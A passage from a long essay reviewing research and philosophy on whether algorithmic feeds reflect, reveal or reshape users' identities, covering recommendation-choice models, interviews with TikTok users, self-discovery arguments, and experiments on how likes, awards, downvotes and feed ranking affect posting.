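Suppose again that she enjoyed the thriller, and let γ be 2, so the score is μ − σ². She then learns from a trustworthy recommendation that her guess about the musical was about right, which leaves the estimate unchanged but reduces the variance to 0.50. The variance for the similar films also falls a little, because they have something in common with the musical.

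| | Expected enjoyment | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar film, before the recommendation | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Musical, before | 0.125 | 0.94 | −0.81 |
| Similar film, after | 0.25 | 0.68 | −0.43 |
| Musical, after | 0.125 | 0.50 | −0.38 |

Ilse picks the musical because the recommendation made it less risky, although it didn't raise how much she expects to enjoy it.

Aridor and colleagues simulated users who each chose 20 items out of 200. Without recommendations, users tended to choose items increasingly similar to their previous choice, especially if they disliked risk. Recommendations weakened this tendency. The users' underlying tastes stayed fixed, so a user whose choices broadened had learned more about their existing tastes.

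Among users who didn't mind risk and got no recommendations, those who made more varied choices tended to enjoy them less. Disappointment had often led them to try something new.

### Broader choices that grow more alike

Recommendations in the simulation also made different people's choices more alike. They reflected how much each item appealed to people in general, which drew users towards the same popular areas.

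*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how everyone's choices can broaden and converge at once. Four users start with one item each (A, B, C and D), and a recommender then gets all four to consume A and B. Each user has gone from one item to two, while the group has gone from four to two. Since people can all come to watch the same things without anyone's own range shrinking, growing uniformity across a platform is poor evidence that individual users have narrower identities.

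Whether choices converge depends on what information the recommender has. The recommender in the simulation had each user's beliefs about the items, but not the part of their enjoyment that was peculiar to them. A system that predicts individual tastes well could make people's choices diverge. When Holtz and colleagues tested personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify, each listener's choices were less varied but differed more from other listeners' choices.

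Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested the informational account on users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than a thousand users, they took the 750 films at the top of the site's list and split them at random into three groups. Over six months, they left the first group alone. They asked users what they expected of films in the second group, which brought those films to mind without endorsing them. For the third group, they asked the same questions and also let the site recommend the films.

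Users watched 1.2 per cent of the films in the group left alone, about 1.4 per cent of those they were only asked about, and about 3 per cent of those in the recommended group. Being reminded of a film therefore increased viewing much less than having it recommended. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and brought their expectations closer to the site's prediction.

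The informational account predicts this, but MovieLens is close to an ideal setting for it. People go there for film advice, and a bad choice can waste two hours. On TikTok, the next video starts with a swipe, before the viewer has formed any expectation of it, and a bad one wastes a few seconds, so fear of wasting time can't explain much about what people watch there.

### Teenagers who recognise themselves

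If feeds reflect their users, users should recognise themselves in them. Seberger, Razi and McDonald (2024), in *For Me or Not for Me?*, interviewed 15 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about their personalised content. The teenagers saw themselves in it so regularly that they were surprised by the occasional mistake, which they scrolled past.

McDonald wrote in The Conversation that the teenagers interviewed blamed a glitch or an accidental tap for videos that didn't fit them. Even when the feed showed them extreme "hypermasculine" videos, they didn't think this reflected on them or look for a cause in their own behaviour. They said the feed neither made them more reflective nor challenged their sense of self.

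These teenagers seem to have judged the feed by their idea of themselves, rather than judging themselves by the feed. That fits the view that feeds reflect their users. But fifteen interviews can't show how common the attitude is, and people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. McDonald thinks the teenagers are wrong to believe they can scroll past the risks to their identity, though she bases this on other research about adolescents and self-image.

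Teenagers in a later study were less sure that their viewing history reflected them when they saw more of it. Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling*, built a tool that maps a person's viewing history on YouTube, TikTok and Netflix, placing similar videos close together. They showed 27 adolescents, mostly aged 13 to 15, maps of their own histories, some of which contained tens of thousands of videos. Many thought the maps were accurate, down to the particular games they played, but others objected. A 14-year-old found much of the map "so irrelevant to what I do", and a 12-year-old who disliked the piano couldn't understand why it was there. A large number didn't remember watching many of the videos. One participant's apparent interest in "writing assistance" came from adverts for Grammarly, a spelling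 and grammar checker.

The maps came from the researchers' software, so the platforms' own profiles may be better or worse. Still, a feed that seems accurate from one video to the next can be based on a history that the user barely recognises.

### What an accurate feed leaves out

A feed can also be accurate and leave out most of a person. If Ilse's feed contains only climbing videos that suit her, she could reasonably call it accurate, even though her accordion, her nursing and her local politics are missing. The teenagers who called their feeds accurate were mostly judging whether the videos they saw suited them. That is easier than judging how much of themselves the feed leaves out, because they don't see the missing videos.

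When users scroll past videos that don't interest them, the platform shows them fewer similar videos, which also makes the feed look more accurate later. Some of the skipped videos will have been plain errors, but users might have become interested in others after seeing a few more like them.

People can recognise themselves in a feed even when it has changed them. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, the gap between one user's interest and the feed shrank from 0.45 to 0.16 after ten items, entirely because the user's interest shifted towards the feed. This user would be more likely to call the feed accurate at the end than at the start.

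A 15-year-old in Kondo and colleagues' study enjoyed seeing a reflection of past viewing and how it had "created the person you are now", and seemed to see no conflict between a feed that reflects someone and one that helps to form them. Others in the study attributed such changes to people they knew. One said her taste was more her own before she began watching what the girls at school liked, and another traced a change to moving schools and meeting people who found different things funny.

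## The case that feeds help people discover who they are

Friends change one another's tastes, but they also notice things about a person that the person has missed. In Brown's example, a mother asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. He may learn something about himself by trying to answer, without her telling him what to want.

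Brown argues that a feed can prompt the same kind of question. His argument is part of a theory of authenticity, or being true to oneself. One part of authenticity is acting on the desires you endorse on reflection, and he believes current feeds make this harder because they rely on clicks. Another part is self-understanding, which includes knowing what those desires are, and he thinks feeds can help with this.

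Some philosophers dislike talk of self-discovery because it suggests that each of us already has a finished self to find. Brown partly agrees. He imagines a woman who became a lawyer to please her parents, and who forms a clear wish to paint only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the job. The question helped to create the wish, but Brown thinks she still needs to know which surroundings suit her and whose company she enjoys, or she will choose badly. In his view, people partly make themselves, and they need accurate information to do it well.

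### Hao's question

Brown's main example is Hao, a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife, Jing, since his early twenties. Jing and some of his friends know that he is attracted to men, but this has never played much part in his life. Then he notices that many of the posts in his feed are aimed at LGBTQ people. He concludes that he behaves like other members of that community, and begins to want to present himself as one of them and explore his bisexuality.

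In 2023, the BBC journalist Ellie House described a similar experience. Netflix had recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify had suggested a playlist with the description "sapphic". House then realised that she was bisexual.

House came to a new belief about her orientation. Hao already knew his, but its importance to his picture of himself changed. Both of their self-concepts changed, and neither seems to have narrowed. If Hao sorted Linville's trait cards before and after, he might well make one more pile the second time.

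The platform plays a small part by showing Hao some posts. He notices a pattern, guesses at the reason, asks himself whether he has more in common with these people than he thought, and answers from his own memories and feelings. Brown says the advice to explore his bisexuality ultimately came from Hao himself. The feed can still add something that friends can't, because a viewing history includes things people never tell anyone. For example, it would show which videos Jing's husband watches twice, which she probably doesn't know.

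*Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self* takes a much less hopeful view, arguing that digital platforms, unlike the many earlier media through which people have come to know themselves, exclude self-reflection. That seems right about how a platform builds a profile, since it can record what people watch without them reflecting on anything. But people can still reflect on the results afterwards, as Hao did.

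### Doyle's objection

The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks there is something wrong with asking an algorithm about your own mind. The objection depends on first-person authority, which Doyle's *There's Something About Authority* defines as the presumption that people speak truly when they say what is currently going on in their conscious minds. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how the speaker went wrong.

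In a later article, *Listening to Algorithms*, Doyle discusses Amazon's Halo, a wristband that predicted its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd to cite your wristband's reading as your reason for saying you were angry. Doyle thinks that when we leave such questions to a device, we "surrender the job of making up our own minds".

Doyle compares this with the use of predictive algorithms in criminal law. Suppose a court keeps a man in prison because most people with his record reoffend. He can protest that he is not most people and that what he does next is up to him. Doyle argues that we are entitled to the same exemption when the prediction is about our own minds, since what we believe, want and intend is up to each of us. In its notice of the article, Parami University describes it as an argument for agentialism, roughly the view that people have authority over their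 own minds because they are the ones who make them up.

The argument is convincing about intentions. If a friend asks whether you are coming to her wedding, "people like me usually do" doesn't answer her, because she is asking for your decision. The argument seems weaker for attraction. Hao can't decide whether men attract him, only whether to tell his colleagues that he is bisexual. The same goes for anger, which people can feel even while insisting they are calm. A prediction could be useful evidence about attraction or anger without making a decision that belongs to the person.

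Brown makes two replies. First, Hao and House don't defer to anything. They use what they see to raise questions that the platform can't answer for them, and Doyle explicitly limits the objection to "pure deference", in which someone accepts a prediction without weighing it against their other evidence. Second, it can be rational to learn about yourself from statistics about similar people. Someone deciding whether to have a child might reasonably ask how parenthood has gone for people with similar lives and personalities. Brown acknowledges that philosophers dispute this, because becoming a parent may change the preferences a person would use to judge the result.

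The first reply works for Hao and House as Brown describes them. How well it works for others depends on how they treat their feeds. Real Life's *Mirror of Your Mind*, an essay on TikTok, describes users who see something surprising on the For You page, the app's main feed, and start to question who they are, as if the app must know something they don't. These users are still asking a question, but anyone who starts by assuming the app is right is already partly deferring to it.

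### Farah's mistake

A more serious problem, according to Brown, is that Hao cannot check why the platform shows him LGBTQ posts. He thinks it does so because he behaves like other LGBTQ people. But if he and Jing live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ population, the platform might be choosing the posts based on his location.

This may not matter much for Hao. He already knows he is bisexual, and he can ask himself how important that is regardless of why the feed showed him the posts. It matters more for Brown's other character, Farah. She grew up in a conservative Muslim family, made progressive Muslim friends while living abroad, and now thinks of herself as progressive. Her feed keeps showing her posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must still behave like a conservative, which annoys her, so she spends more time with her progressive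 friends and limits contact with her relatives.

But suppose Farah lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, and the platform chose the posts mainly because of where she lives. Then she has pulled away from her family to overcome a trait she may not have. She might be happier for it, Brown says, but she acted on a false belief about herself.

Hao uses his feed as a reminder, while Farah uses hers as evidence of what she is like. A feed can be useful evidence of a trait, but how useful depends on how often the same posts reach people without the trait. Suppose 50 of a platform's 1,000 users would recognise that they were bisexual if they thought about it. The platform shows a lot of LGBTQ videos to 30 of them. It also shows a lot to 95 of the other 950, because of where they live, whom they follow or which series they have just finished.

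So 125 people have a feed that might surprise them, and 30 of those, or 24 per cent, are bisexual. On these invented figures, a user with such a feed should raise her estimate of the chance that she is bisexual from 5 per cent to 24. That gives her good reason to ask whether she is bisexual but little reason to assume it, which fits Brown's distinction between a prompt and deference. If the platform based her feed only on her neighbourhood, she could learn nothing from it that she couldn't learn from her address.

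Real users have no such figures, so Brown wants platforms to explain their recommendations in detail. He thinks telling Hao that "users like you" engaged with similar posts would be useless, because Hao needs to know whether "like you" refers to what he watches or where he lives, and how much each counted. Brown compares this with advice about a job. "You should take it" is worth something from a partner of fourteen years, but "you should take it, because you'd be a great manager" gives you a reason you can examine and reject.

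Platforms may not be able to give reasons of that sort. Brown acknowledges that engineers cannot yet explain the most complex recommenders. There may also be no reason that would mean anything to a person. In 2018, Black Netflix users reported that the service seemed to be choosing films for them by race. Brown's explanation is that a system built to predict engagement can end up sorting people by race, without anyone intending it, if that improves the predictions. Hao might see the videos he does because he finishes the same ones as 40,000 strangers, and he would still have to work out what he has in common with those people.

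*Track Thyself?* (2024), a philosophical article on technology and self-knowledge, also makes a case for transparency. It accepts that algorithmic profiles can inform people about themselves, but argues that profiling typically hinders critical thinking about that information. More user control, however, could make discovery less likely. Brown points out that if Spotify had recommended only what House asked for, she would probably never have seen a sapphic playlist.

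### "TikTok made me gay"

In 2021 the singer Sarah Barrios posted a short song about coming out as bisexual, in which she credited TikTok with making her gay. Most of the more than 5,000 comments came from people who agreed or recognised themselves in the song, though some objected that this was not how it worked. Heggestad's *Coming Out through Algorithms* discusses the song alongside articles and forum posts that make similar claims about the app.

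Heggestad thinks these claims leave out most of what happened. TikTok predicts that certain videos will appeal to a user. The user notices that the videos are by and for queer people. She then infers for herself that "the algorithm" thinks she wants such videos, and from this that it thinks she is gay. A writer for The Cut attributed TikTok's knowledge of its users to "sorcery", but mentioned in passing that she had been watching and interacting with the videos all along.

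For contrast, Heggestad describes a sixteen-question "Am I Gay?" quiz on WikiHow, which nearly ten million people have taken. Anyone who takes it a few times can work out its rules, under which people who mostly choose the first answer get the result that they might be gay. One question is whether the person sees queer creators in their feed. The quiz may therefore count someone's feed as evidence of their sexuality, even though nobody outside the company can inspect the system that produces it.

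It is hard to tell discovery from influence in these stories. Suppose Tess, a 26-year-old who has only dated men, spends a year on TikTok, sees more and more videos by lesbians and comes out. She may have been attracted to women for years without admitting it, and lingered over the videos for that reason. Or she may have known about the attraction but not thought it counted until she heard other women describe the same thing. Barrios may be closer to this case, since she sings that she always knew she wasn't straight. Or the videos might have changed what Tess wanted. She might also have come out that year without TikTok.

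Tess could sincerely say in all of these cases that TikTok knew before she did. As with Mira's running videos, the platform's logs wouldn't show which case was true. Tess's memory might not help much either, because people who come to see themselves differently tend to reinterpret their past to match and see ordinary friendships as clues.

Most people who hear the story will assume that the attraction was already there. The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* assumes this about House, saying that the videos didn't make her bisexual and that Netflix had picked up on signs she had missed. The assumption seems reasonable, but it comes from what people believe about sexual orientation, not from the story itself. If Tess had spent the year watching pottery videos and then bought a kiln, most people would say she had acquired a taste for pottery. Coming-out stories are therefore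 a doubtful guide to whether feeds reveal other interests or create them.

The distinction also matters politically. The accusation that social media "grooms" young people into being gay treats orientation as the result of a single influence, and Heggestad hopes that a fuller account of how people come to understand themselves will weaken it. Brown's theory depends less on a sharp distinction, because he already allows that a question can help create a desire. He can count Tess's story as a good one if she endorses the result on reflection and, unlike Farah, hasn't been misled about herself.

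Published stories also come mostly from people whose surprising feed turned out to be right about them. On the invented platform above, 30 people could write an article about how their feed reflected something about them before they recognized it, while the other 95 could at most joke about the mismatch. Many people have made such jokes. Real Life reports that a Twitter search for "TikTok thinks I'm" turned up numerous users who were bemused that the app had apparently got them wrong.

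### What users told interviewers

Interviews reach some of the people who would never write an article, but the best-known term from this research, the "algorithmized self", originally came from a study that didn't use them. For *TikTok and the "Algorithmized Self"* (2020), Bhandari and Bimo studied TikTok's publicity and press coverage of the app, then each used it for at least half an hour a day for a month and took notes. They compared TikTok with older networks such as Facebook, where people work out who they are through their friends and followers. On TikTok, they argued, people mainly deal with their own videos and with a feed that repeatedly confronts them with aspects of their own personas.

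Two years later, Bhandari and Bimo's *Why's Everyone on TikTok Now?* (2022) added 14 interviews to a similar examination of the app. It reports three themes: users' awareness of the algorithm, content without context, and self-creation across several platforms. The interviews with other users gave the idea some support, but Bhandari and Bimo already had the term when they published the interviews.

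Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Crystal*, describe users' views more fully. They interviewed 24 students, aged 18 to 43, at two community colleges and a private university in California between February and May 2021. Three-quarters were women, and all took part for course credit. Most watched videos more than they posted them, which fits poorly with the importance Bhandari and Bimo gave to people's own videos.

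The crystal is a metaphor for a feed that reflects many sides of a person and changes as the person does. Participants liked this about their feeds. One woman listed education, pets, theatre, horses and a particular style of humour among her interests, and was pleased that TikTok blended them all into one page. It also started showing her frog videos again after a while without any. Her Instagram Explore page was still full of Disney from a phase at 16. She was sick of it and used the page less and less.

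Her case is weak evidence against the idea that people come to resemble what their feeds show them. One of her two profiles was years out of date, and she didn't go back to Disney or start thinking of herself as a fan again. But she also had TikTok, and a feed may have less influence on people who can leave it for a better one.

The students mostly described recognizing things they already knew about themselves. The closest thing to discovery came from a Mexican woman who had found it hard to learn Spanish. TikTok showed her videos about "no sabo kids", a name for people in her position that plays on a common mistake in Spanish. She already knew she couldn't speak the language well, but she found that many others loved Mexican culture and couldn't speak Spanish either, and she enjoyed seeing them come together. Lee and colleagues call this "mere belonging", a feeling of connection to strangers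 that needs little or no contact.

Other participants were less comfortable with what they saw. A few believed that the feed matched their interests but disliked the result, such as repeated videos about snack foods, an interest they considered unhealthy. Some tried to change the feed's profile of them. One white woman noticed that she was seeing mostly white people and began liking more videos by Black creators.

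Lee and colleagues also report that participants tended to talk about the algorithm as if it were a person. One compared it to a Pokémon that turns into whoever is in front of it, and others called it a people-pleaser. But the interviewers had asked them to describe it as a person, so the question may partly explain the finding. The study also recruited only active users, which left out anyone who had quit because the feed didn't seem to reflect who they were. *Not Just 'For You'* (Cullen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the crystal framework to communication and to how people work on their identities through the For You page.

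People from marginalised groups have described feeds less favourably. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States about their folk theories, or informal explanations of how the feed works. Participants believed that TikTok suppressed content connected with marginalised identities, including those based on race, body size, disability, class and being LGBTQ. Karizat and colleagues call this the Identity Strainer Theory, because users imagined the algorithm filtering out some identities. In response, participants changed how they used the app, partly to make their profiles match how they saw themselves and partly to resist the suppression.

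Feeds can also show people stereotypes about their own group. Latinx users in *We're not all construction workers* (2024), which interviewed 19 people and surveyed 59, had built feeds that affirmed their identity, but they kept seeing violence, stereotypes and assumptions about language there too. In *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, Black creators said the platform pushed them into a few set stories about Black women. Someone who used such a feed to learn about people like themselves would learn partly from stereotypes.

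These studies are good evidence of how people understand their feeds and what they say they did as a result. If a woman believes that TikTok hides videos by people who look like her, she may change how she posts or stop posting, even if it doesn't. To find out whether TikTok suppressed such videos, researchers would need to compare the reach of similar videos from different people. Asking more users wouldn't help much. Schellewald (2022) studied young adults on TikTok and argues in *Theorizing "Stories About Algorithms"* that telling stories about algorithms doesn't make people more knowledgeable about them.

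Interviews are even worse at showing what a feed caused. *The For You Effect*, a master's thesis based on diaries and interviews with seven women, concludes that self-perception and the platform's influence "are not separate processes". Its evidence supports the weaker claim that the women couldn't separate the two when they looked back.

Small samples can also miss discovery if it is rare. Lee and colleagues stopped recruiting when new participants began to express similar ideas, which is a sensible rule for finding common attitudes. But if one active user in twenty had learned something important about themselves from a feed, a random sample of 24 would have a 29 per cent chance of including none of them, and a sample of 15 a 46 per cent chance. A survey of several thousand people could count those who report such an experience, though it would still rely on their own accounts of what the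 feed had done.

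## Does ranking change what people post?

What people post is easier to study than how they see themselves, because platforms keep dated records of posts. Researchers can use these records to count whether someone posts more about climbing than she used to, instead of asking her. In a few cases, they have also run randomized experiments and measured whether posting changed.

Ranking could affect her posts through audience response or through exposure to other people's posts. Her climbing clips get two hundred likes each and her band's recordings get six, so she may post more often, or more about climbing. If her feed is full of climbers who write short, joking captions, she may also begin to write that way, whether or not anyone likes the result. Most of the experiments study audience response, and most of those count posts without examining their content.

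### Likes as rewards

In reward learning theory, animals, including people, learn from the rewards their actions bring and act faster when rewards have been plentiful. For example, a rat presses a lever more often when it gets more food for doing so. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people likewise post more often when they get more likes.

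The theory balances two costs. Posting again straight away takes effort, since there are new photographs to take, but waiting means missing likes. If τ is the number of days between posts, C is the effort and R is the number of likes a person has been getting per day, the simplest version puts the cost of a gap at

C/τ + Rτ

Suppose C is 40 and R is 10. A gap of two days gives a loss of 20 + 20 = 40, while gaps of one day and four days both give 50, so this person should post every two days. If the likes quadruple, raising R to 40, the best gap halves to one day.

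Lindström and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. They waited about 18 per cent less time between posts, a difference of about eight hours, when the model estimated that their recent rewards were high rather than low. On the forums, the difference was between 8 and 18 per cent.

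People don't get likes at random, though. Someone on holiday might take better photographs, post more of them and get more likes, even if the likes had no effect on their posting. So Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes from supposed fellow users. The gaps between posts were 10.9 per cent longer when each meme got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. Outside events such as a holiday can't explain that difference, but the experiment only tested strangers posting memes in one short session.

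A later analysis of 1.2 million posts by 3,500 users, *Why People Post* by Nitsch, Wertenbroch and Plassmann, found what looks like the opposite, that people posted again sooner after a post that got fewer likes. They think people post when they expect the next post to leave them with a higher status than they have now. On this account, a popular post raises someone's current status more than it raises their expectations, so they have less reason to post again soon, while an unpopular one leaves them with status to regain. This would help explain why people keep posting even though the median tweet by the median user gets no likes.

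The two findings can both be true, because Lindström and colleagues looked at rewards averaged over many posts and Nitsch and colleagues looked at the last one. Ilse might post more often in a year when her clips average two hundred likes than in a year when they average fifty, and still post again sooner after a clip that gets few likes than after one that gets many. But the second finding also has more mundane explanations. Someone who announces a wedding gets many likes and then has nothing comparable to post for months. A quick second post may also draw attention away from the first, in which case the short gap caused the low count. Nitsch and colleagues controlled for time of posting and for differences between users, but those controls wouldn't remove either problem.

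### Boosting 1.6 million people

Measuring the effect of likes on a real platform requires random variation in who receives them. Twitter couldn't make its users like posts, and Mummalaneni and colleagues considered fake likes unacceptable. The boost described earlier, which multiplied the relevance scores of 1.6 million randomly chosen users' posts by 16, instead served as an encouragement design, in which researchers randomly change how likely something is to happen and leave the rest to the participants.

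Suppose researchers want to know whether exercise helps people sleep. They give a gym pass to a random half of their volunteers. Some people with a pass never go, and some without one go anyway. But because the passes were assigned at random, if the pass holders sleep better on average, the pass must be the cause. If passes lead to two extra visits a week and ten extra minutes of sleep a night, each weekly visit adds about five minutes a night. This estimate assumes that the pass affects sleep only through the visits.

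In the Twitter study, the boost corresponded to the pass, and the likes, reposts and replies corresponded to the visits. Mummalaneni and colleagues then recorded what people did in the two weeks after the boost ended.

| Over the following two weeks | Average without boost | Increase with boost | Increase in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Twitter | 589 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Tweets written | 38.3 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
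| Likes given to others | 145 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The boosted users received 456 more reactions each on average, and posted one extra tweet for about every 690 extra reactions. Most of the extra reactions went to a few popular accounts, whose owners may hardly notice another thousand likes, and the typical user got none, so this low average doesn't show that people are almost indifferent to their audience.

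Mummalaneni and colleagues therefore used machine learning to estimate how different kinds of user respond to a single extra reaction. They estimated that the average user wrote one more tweet for every 24 extra reactions, but most people barely responded, and the median user wrote one more for every 110 or so. The average user spent 8 seconds longer on Twitter for each extra reaction, while the most responsive 1 per cent spent well over two minutes longer. These highly responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers than others, but to visit less regularly. Some may have been lapsed users who came back because people had suddenly started responding to them.

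That portrait may partly reflect where people lived. The model predicted each person's response from their country and earlier activity, and being in Mexico had by far the largest coefficient, adding 1.94 minutes per reaction, compared with 0.04 for the United States. About 3 per cent of participants were in Mexico, so they may well make up much of the top 1 per cent, and their response could reflect something that happened there in September 2021 rather than a love of attention. The boost may also have brought people new followers, who could have encouraged them to post independently of the likes. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no sign that this distorted their estimates, but they couldn't rule it out.

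### Going viral, and getting three comments

Other research has found much larger effects. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, used two billion Reddit posts from 2005 to 2022 to study what people do after going viral. A post only had to reach the top fifth by upvotes, Reddit's version of likes, to count as viral. People who went viral posted 183 per cent more a day over the following month, or nearly three times as much. Among nine thousand TikTok users, the increase was 190 per cent.

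Virality isn't random either, but Srinivasan compared people whose posts went viral with others who had been posting at a similar rate and whose posts hadn't taken off. Output jumped at once and then faded, which is hard to explain by people gradually getting better at posting. Other explanations are still possible, since someone whose photograph of a flooded street goes viral may post more that month because the flooding continues.

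Srinivasan also found that the first 20 upvotes greatly increased output, while the next 200 added little. This partly explains why the Twitter boost had so little effect on average, since most of the extra reactions went to accounts that already had plenty. Similarly, Lindström and colleagues found that Instagram users with more followers seemed to value each like less.

Srinivasan was more willing than Mummalaneni and colleagues to use fake attention. In a field experiment on Reddit, bots running on OpenAI's models added comments to randomly chosen posts. Receiving three comments led people to make 15 per cent more posts over the next week, but receiving six had no effect. This seems to be partly because the comments drew more downvotes and more accusations of being bots when there were six. People posted more after comments that were well received and less after those that were badly received.

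*Posting Politics* (2025), a Columbia University dissertation, found in experiments that Reddit awards led new users to write more comments but had little effect on veterans. There was weak evidence that awards had the opposite effect on people who wrote original posts. Attention seems to encourage newcomers most, which again fits the idea that the first few reactions matter more than the rest.

These all measure how much people post. Ilse could post three times as much of everything without narrowing how she presents herself.

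### More of the same

Researchers did examine content in another Reddit experiment. Over two months, they anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users (*How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*). The experiment's 2020 working paper, *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty*, reports that an award made people 6.6 per cent more likely to post again and made their posts about 40 per cent longer. Their new posts were also more similar to their old ones, especially the one that had won the award.

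This is the most direct evidence that approval narrows what people post, because the approval was given at random. However, an award is much rarer than a like, and recipients may treat it as a request for more of the same. Ranking distributes ordinary approval every day, in small and unequal amounts.

Adelani, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Community Feedback Effect on Topic Choice in Social Media*, studied that kind. They followed 7,072 Reddit users and 6,882 widely retweeted Twitter accounts for six months in 2016, and asked whether people were more likely to stay on a topic when their last post about it had done well. On Reddit each community counted as a topic, and on Twitter software sorted the tweets into a hundred. The model was

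Chance of staying on topic = S(own habits + current events + α × feedback)

where S turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Feedback means how quickly a post gathered comments or retweets compared with the same person's other posts, and α is how strongly that person responds to it.

The term for current events is essential. During a cup final, posts about football get more replies and people also write more about football, whether or not the replies influence them. Adelani and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, half of whom responded to feedback. The model classified 99 per cent of them as responsive without the events term, but classified about 94 per cent correctly with it. Any study of likes and topics that ignores the news could overstate the effect of feedback in the same way.

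Among the real users, 33 per cent on Reddit and 14 per cent on Twitter were more likely to stay on a topic after more feedback, and very few were less likely to. For the responsive users, getting one of their best responses instead of a middling one raised the chance of staying on topic by a median of 2 percentage points on Reddit and 6 on Twitter. The model's predictions became about 15 points more accurate when it included the topics someone usually posted about, but less than a fifth of a point more accurate when it included how their last post had done.

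Suppose Ilse posts only about climbing and her band, equally often, and follows a post with another on the same subject 46 per cent of the time. If every climbing clip did very well, and this raised the figure for climbing to 52 per cent, climbing would go from 50 to 53 per cent of her posts. This exaggerates the effect, since her posts can't all be among her best performers.

The effect could still be larger than it looks. Adelani and colleagues point out that the software put some tweets under the wrong topic, which would hide part of any real pattern. The model could also miss a slower influence. If years of likes had gradually led Ilse to post mostly about climbing, the model would attribute that to her habits. None of this shows whether she would come to see herself differently as a result.

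### After a downvote

Disapproval may affect people more than praise does. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied four news sites where readers rated one another's comments. People wrote more after bad ratings, and their comments were worse. Good ratings didn't lead people to write more or better comments.

A more recent study of Reddit by Deolankar, Fong and Sriram found a similar effect on how much people post, but a more positive one on what they post. The researchers followed 17,525 users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments, as Dolan (2026) describes in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* People with provocative opinions may both attract downvotes and post a lot, so simply comparing downvoted users with others would mislead. The researchers instead used the fact that a fall in karma,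 a user's public score, is more noticeable from 101 to 99 than from 102 to 100, although both are a loss of two. Comparing people on either side of such a threshold shows the effect of noticing a loss.

People who lost a noticeable amount of karma posted more afterwards, apparently to win it back, and the increase lasted until they had. They kept posting in the communities that had downvoted them and also tried new ones, so the range of places they posted widened rather than narrowed. When an intensely worded comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to write more mildly the next time the same topic came up. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* reports no equivalent effect from positive feedback.

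The result about tone applies only to people who raised the topic again. It leaves out anyone who took offence and never mentioned it again, and those people may have been the angriest. According to the University of Michigan's account, the pattern also may not hold for subjects such as politics and religion. There is some support for the rise in posting. In *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026) found that a restaurant review site received fewer but better reviews after it disabled downvotes.

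Downvotes are also a poor guide to how most ranked feeds discourage people. On Instagram or TikTok, an unpopular post usually gets little or no response. A Reddit user whose comment scores minus forty knows that people read it and disliked it, but Ilse can learn much less from six likes on the accordion post.

### Showing people more outrage

The second way ranking can affect what people post is by changing what they see. The best experiment on this took place on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady and colleagues, who published the results in *Nature* in 2026, randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, imitating X and Facebook, the second listed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence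 of extreme and very frequent posters.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, before the election, the engagement-ranked feed showed people roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. It also changed what people believed about others on the network, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Brady says engagement ranking shapes what people see "more reliably than it shapes individual actions", at least over two months.

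Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) mentions a likely reason. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or morally charged posts, whichever feed they had, because a small minority produces and shares most of them. An effect on such rare behaviour is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of people on the newest-first feed shared a toxic post and engagement ranking raised this to 3 per cent, the increase would be half the original rate. But with about 667 people in each group, that would be 13 people against 20, a difference that chance alone often produces.

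A simple comparison of two groups this size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, and would be more likely to detect a larger change in ordinary posting. So the experiment is reasonably good evidence that eight weeks of an angrier feed doesn't make most people post more angrily. It is weaker evidence about the few who were already posting angrily.

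### Picking up a feed's language

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's words and phrases, which linguists call convergence. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect between people and feeds. Its data, also from Bluesky, contain 235 million posts and end in March 2024. The study covers three opt-in feeds: News, which collects posts from news organisations; Science, with posts by researchers and science communicators; and Blacksky, which centres on Black users.

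The data don't record when someone first looked at a feed, so Pal and colleagues counted people as exposed from the first time they liked, shared, bookmarked or otherwise engaged with its content. They compared each feed's users with people who never engaged with that feed but had posted about as often beforehand, in similar words and a similar style. After matching, each feed had between 56,000 and 95,000 exposed users and a slightly larger comparison group.

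The exposed users' writing ended up closer to the feed's. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A value of 0.40 means the average exposed user scored higher than about 66 per cent of the comparison group.

| | News | Blacksky | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the feed in style | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
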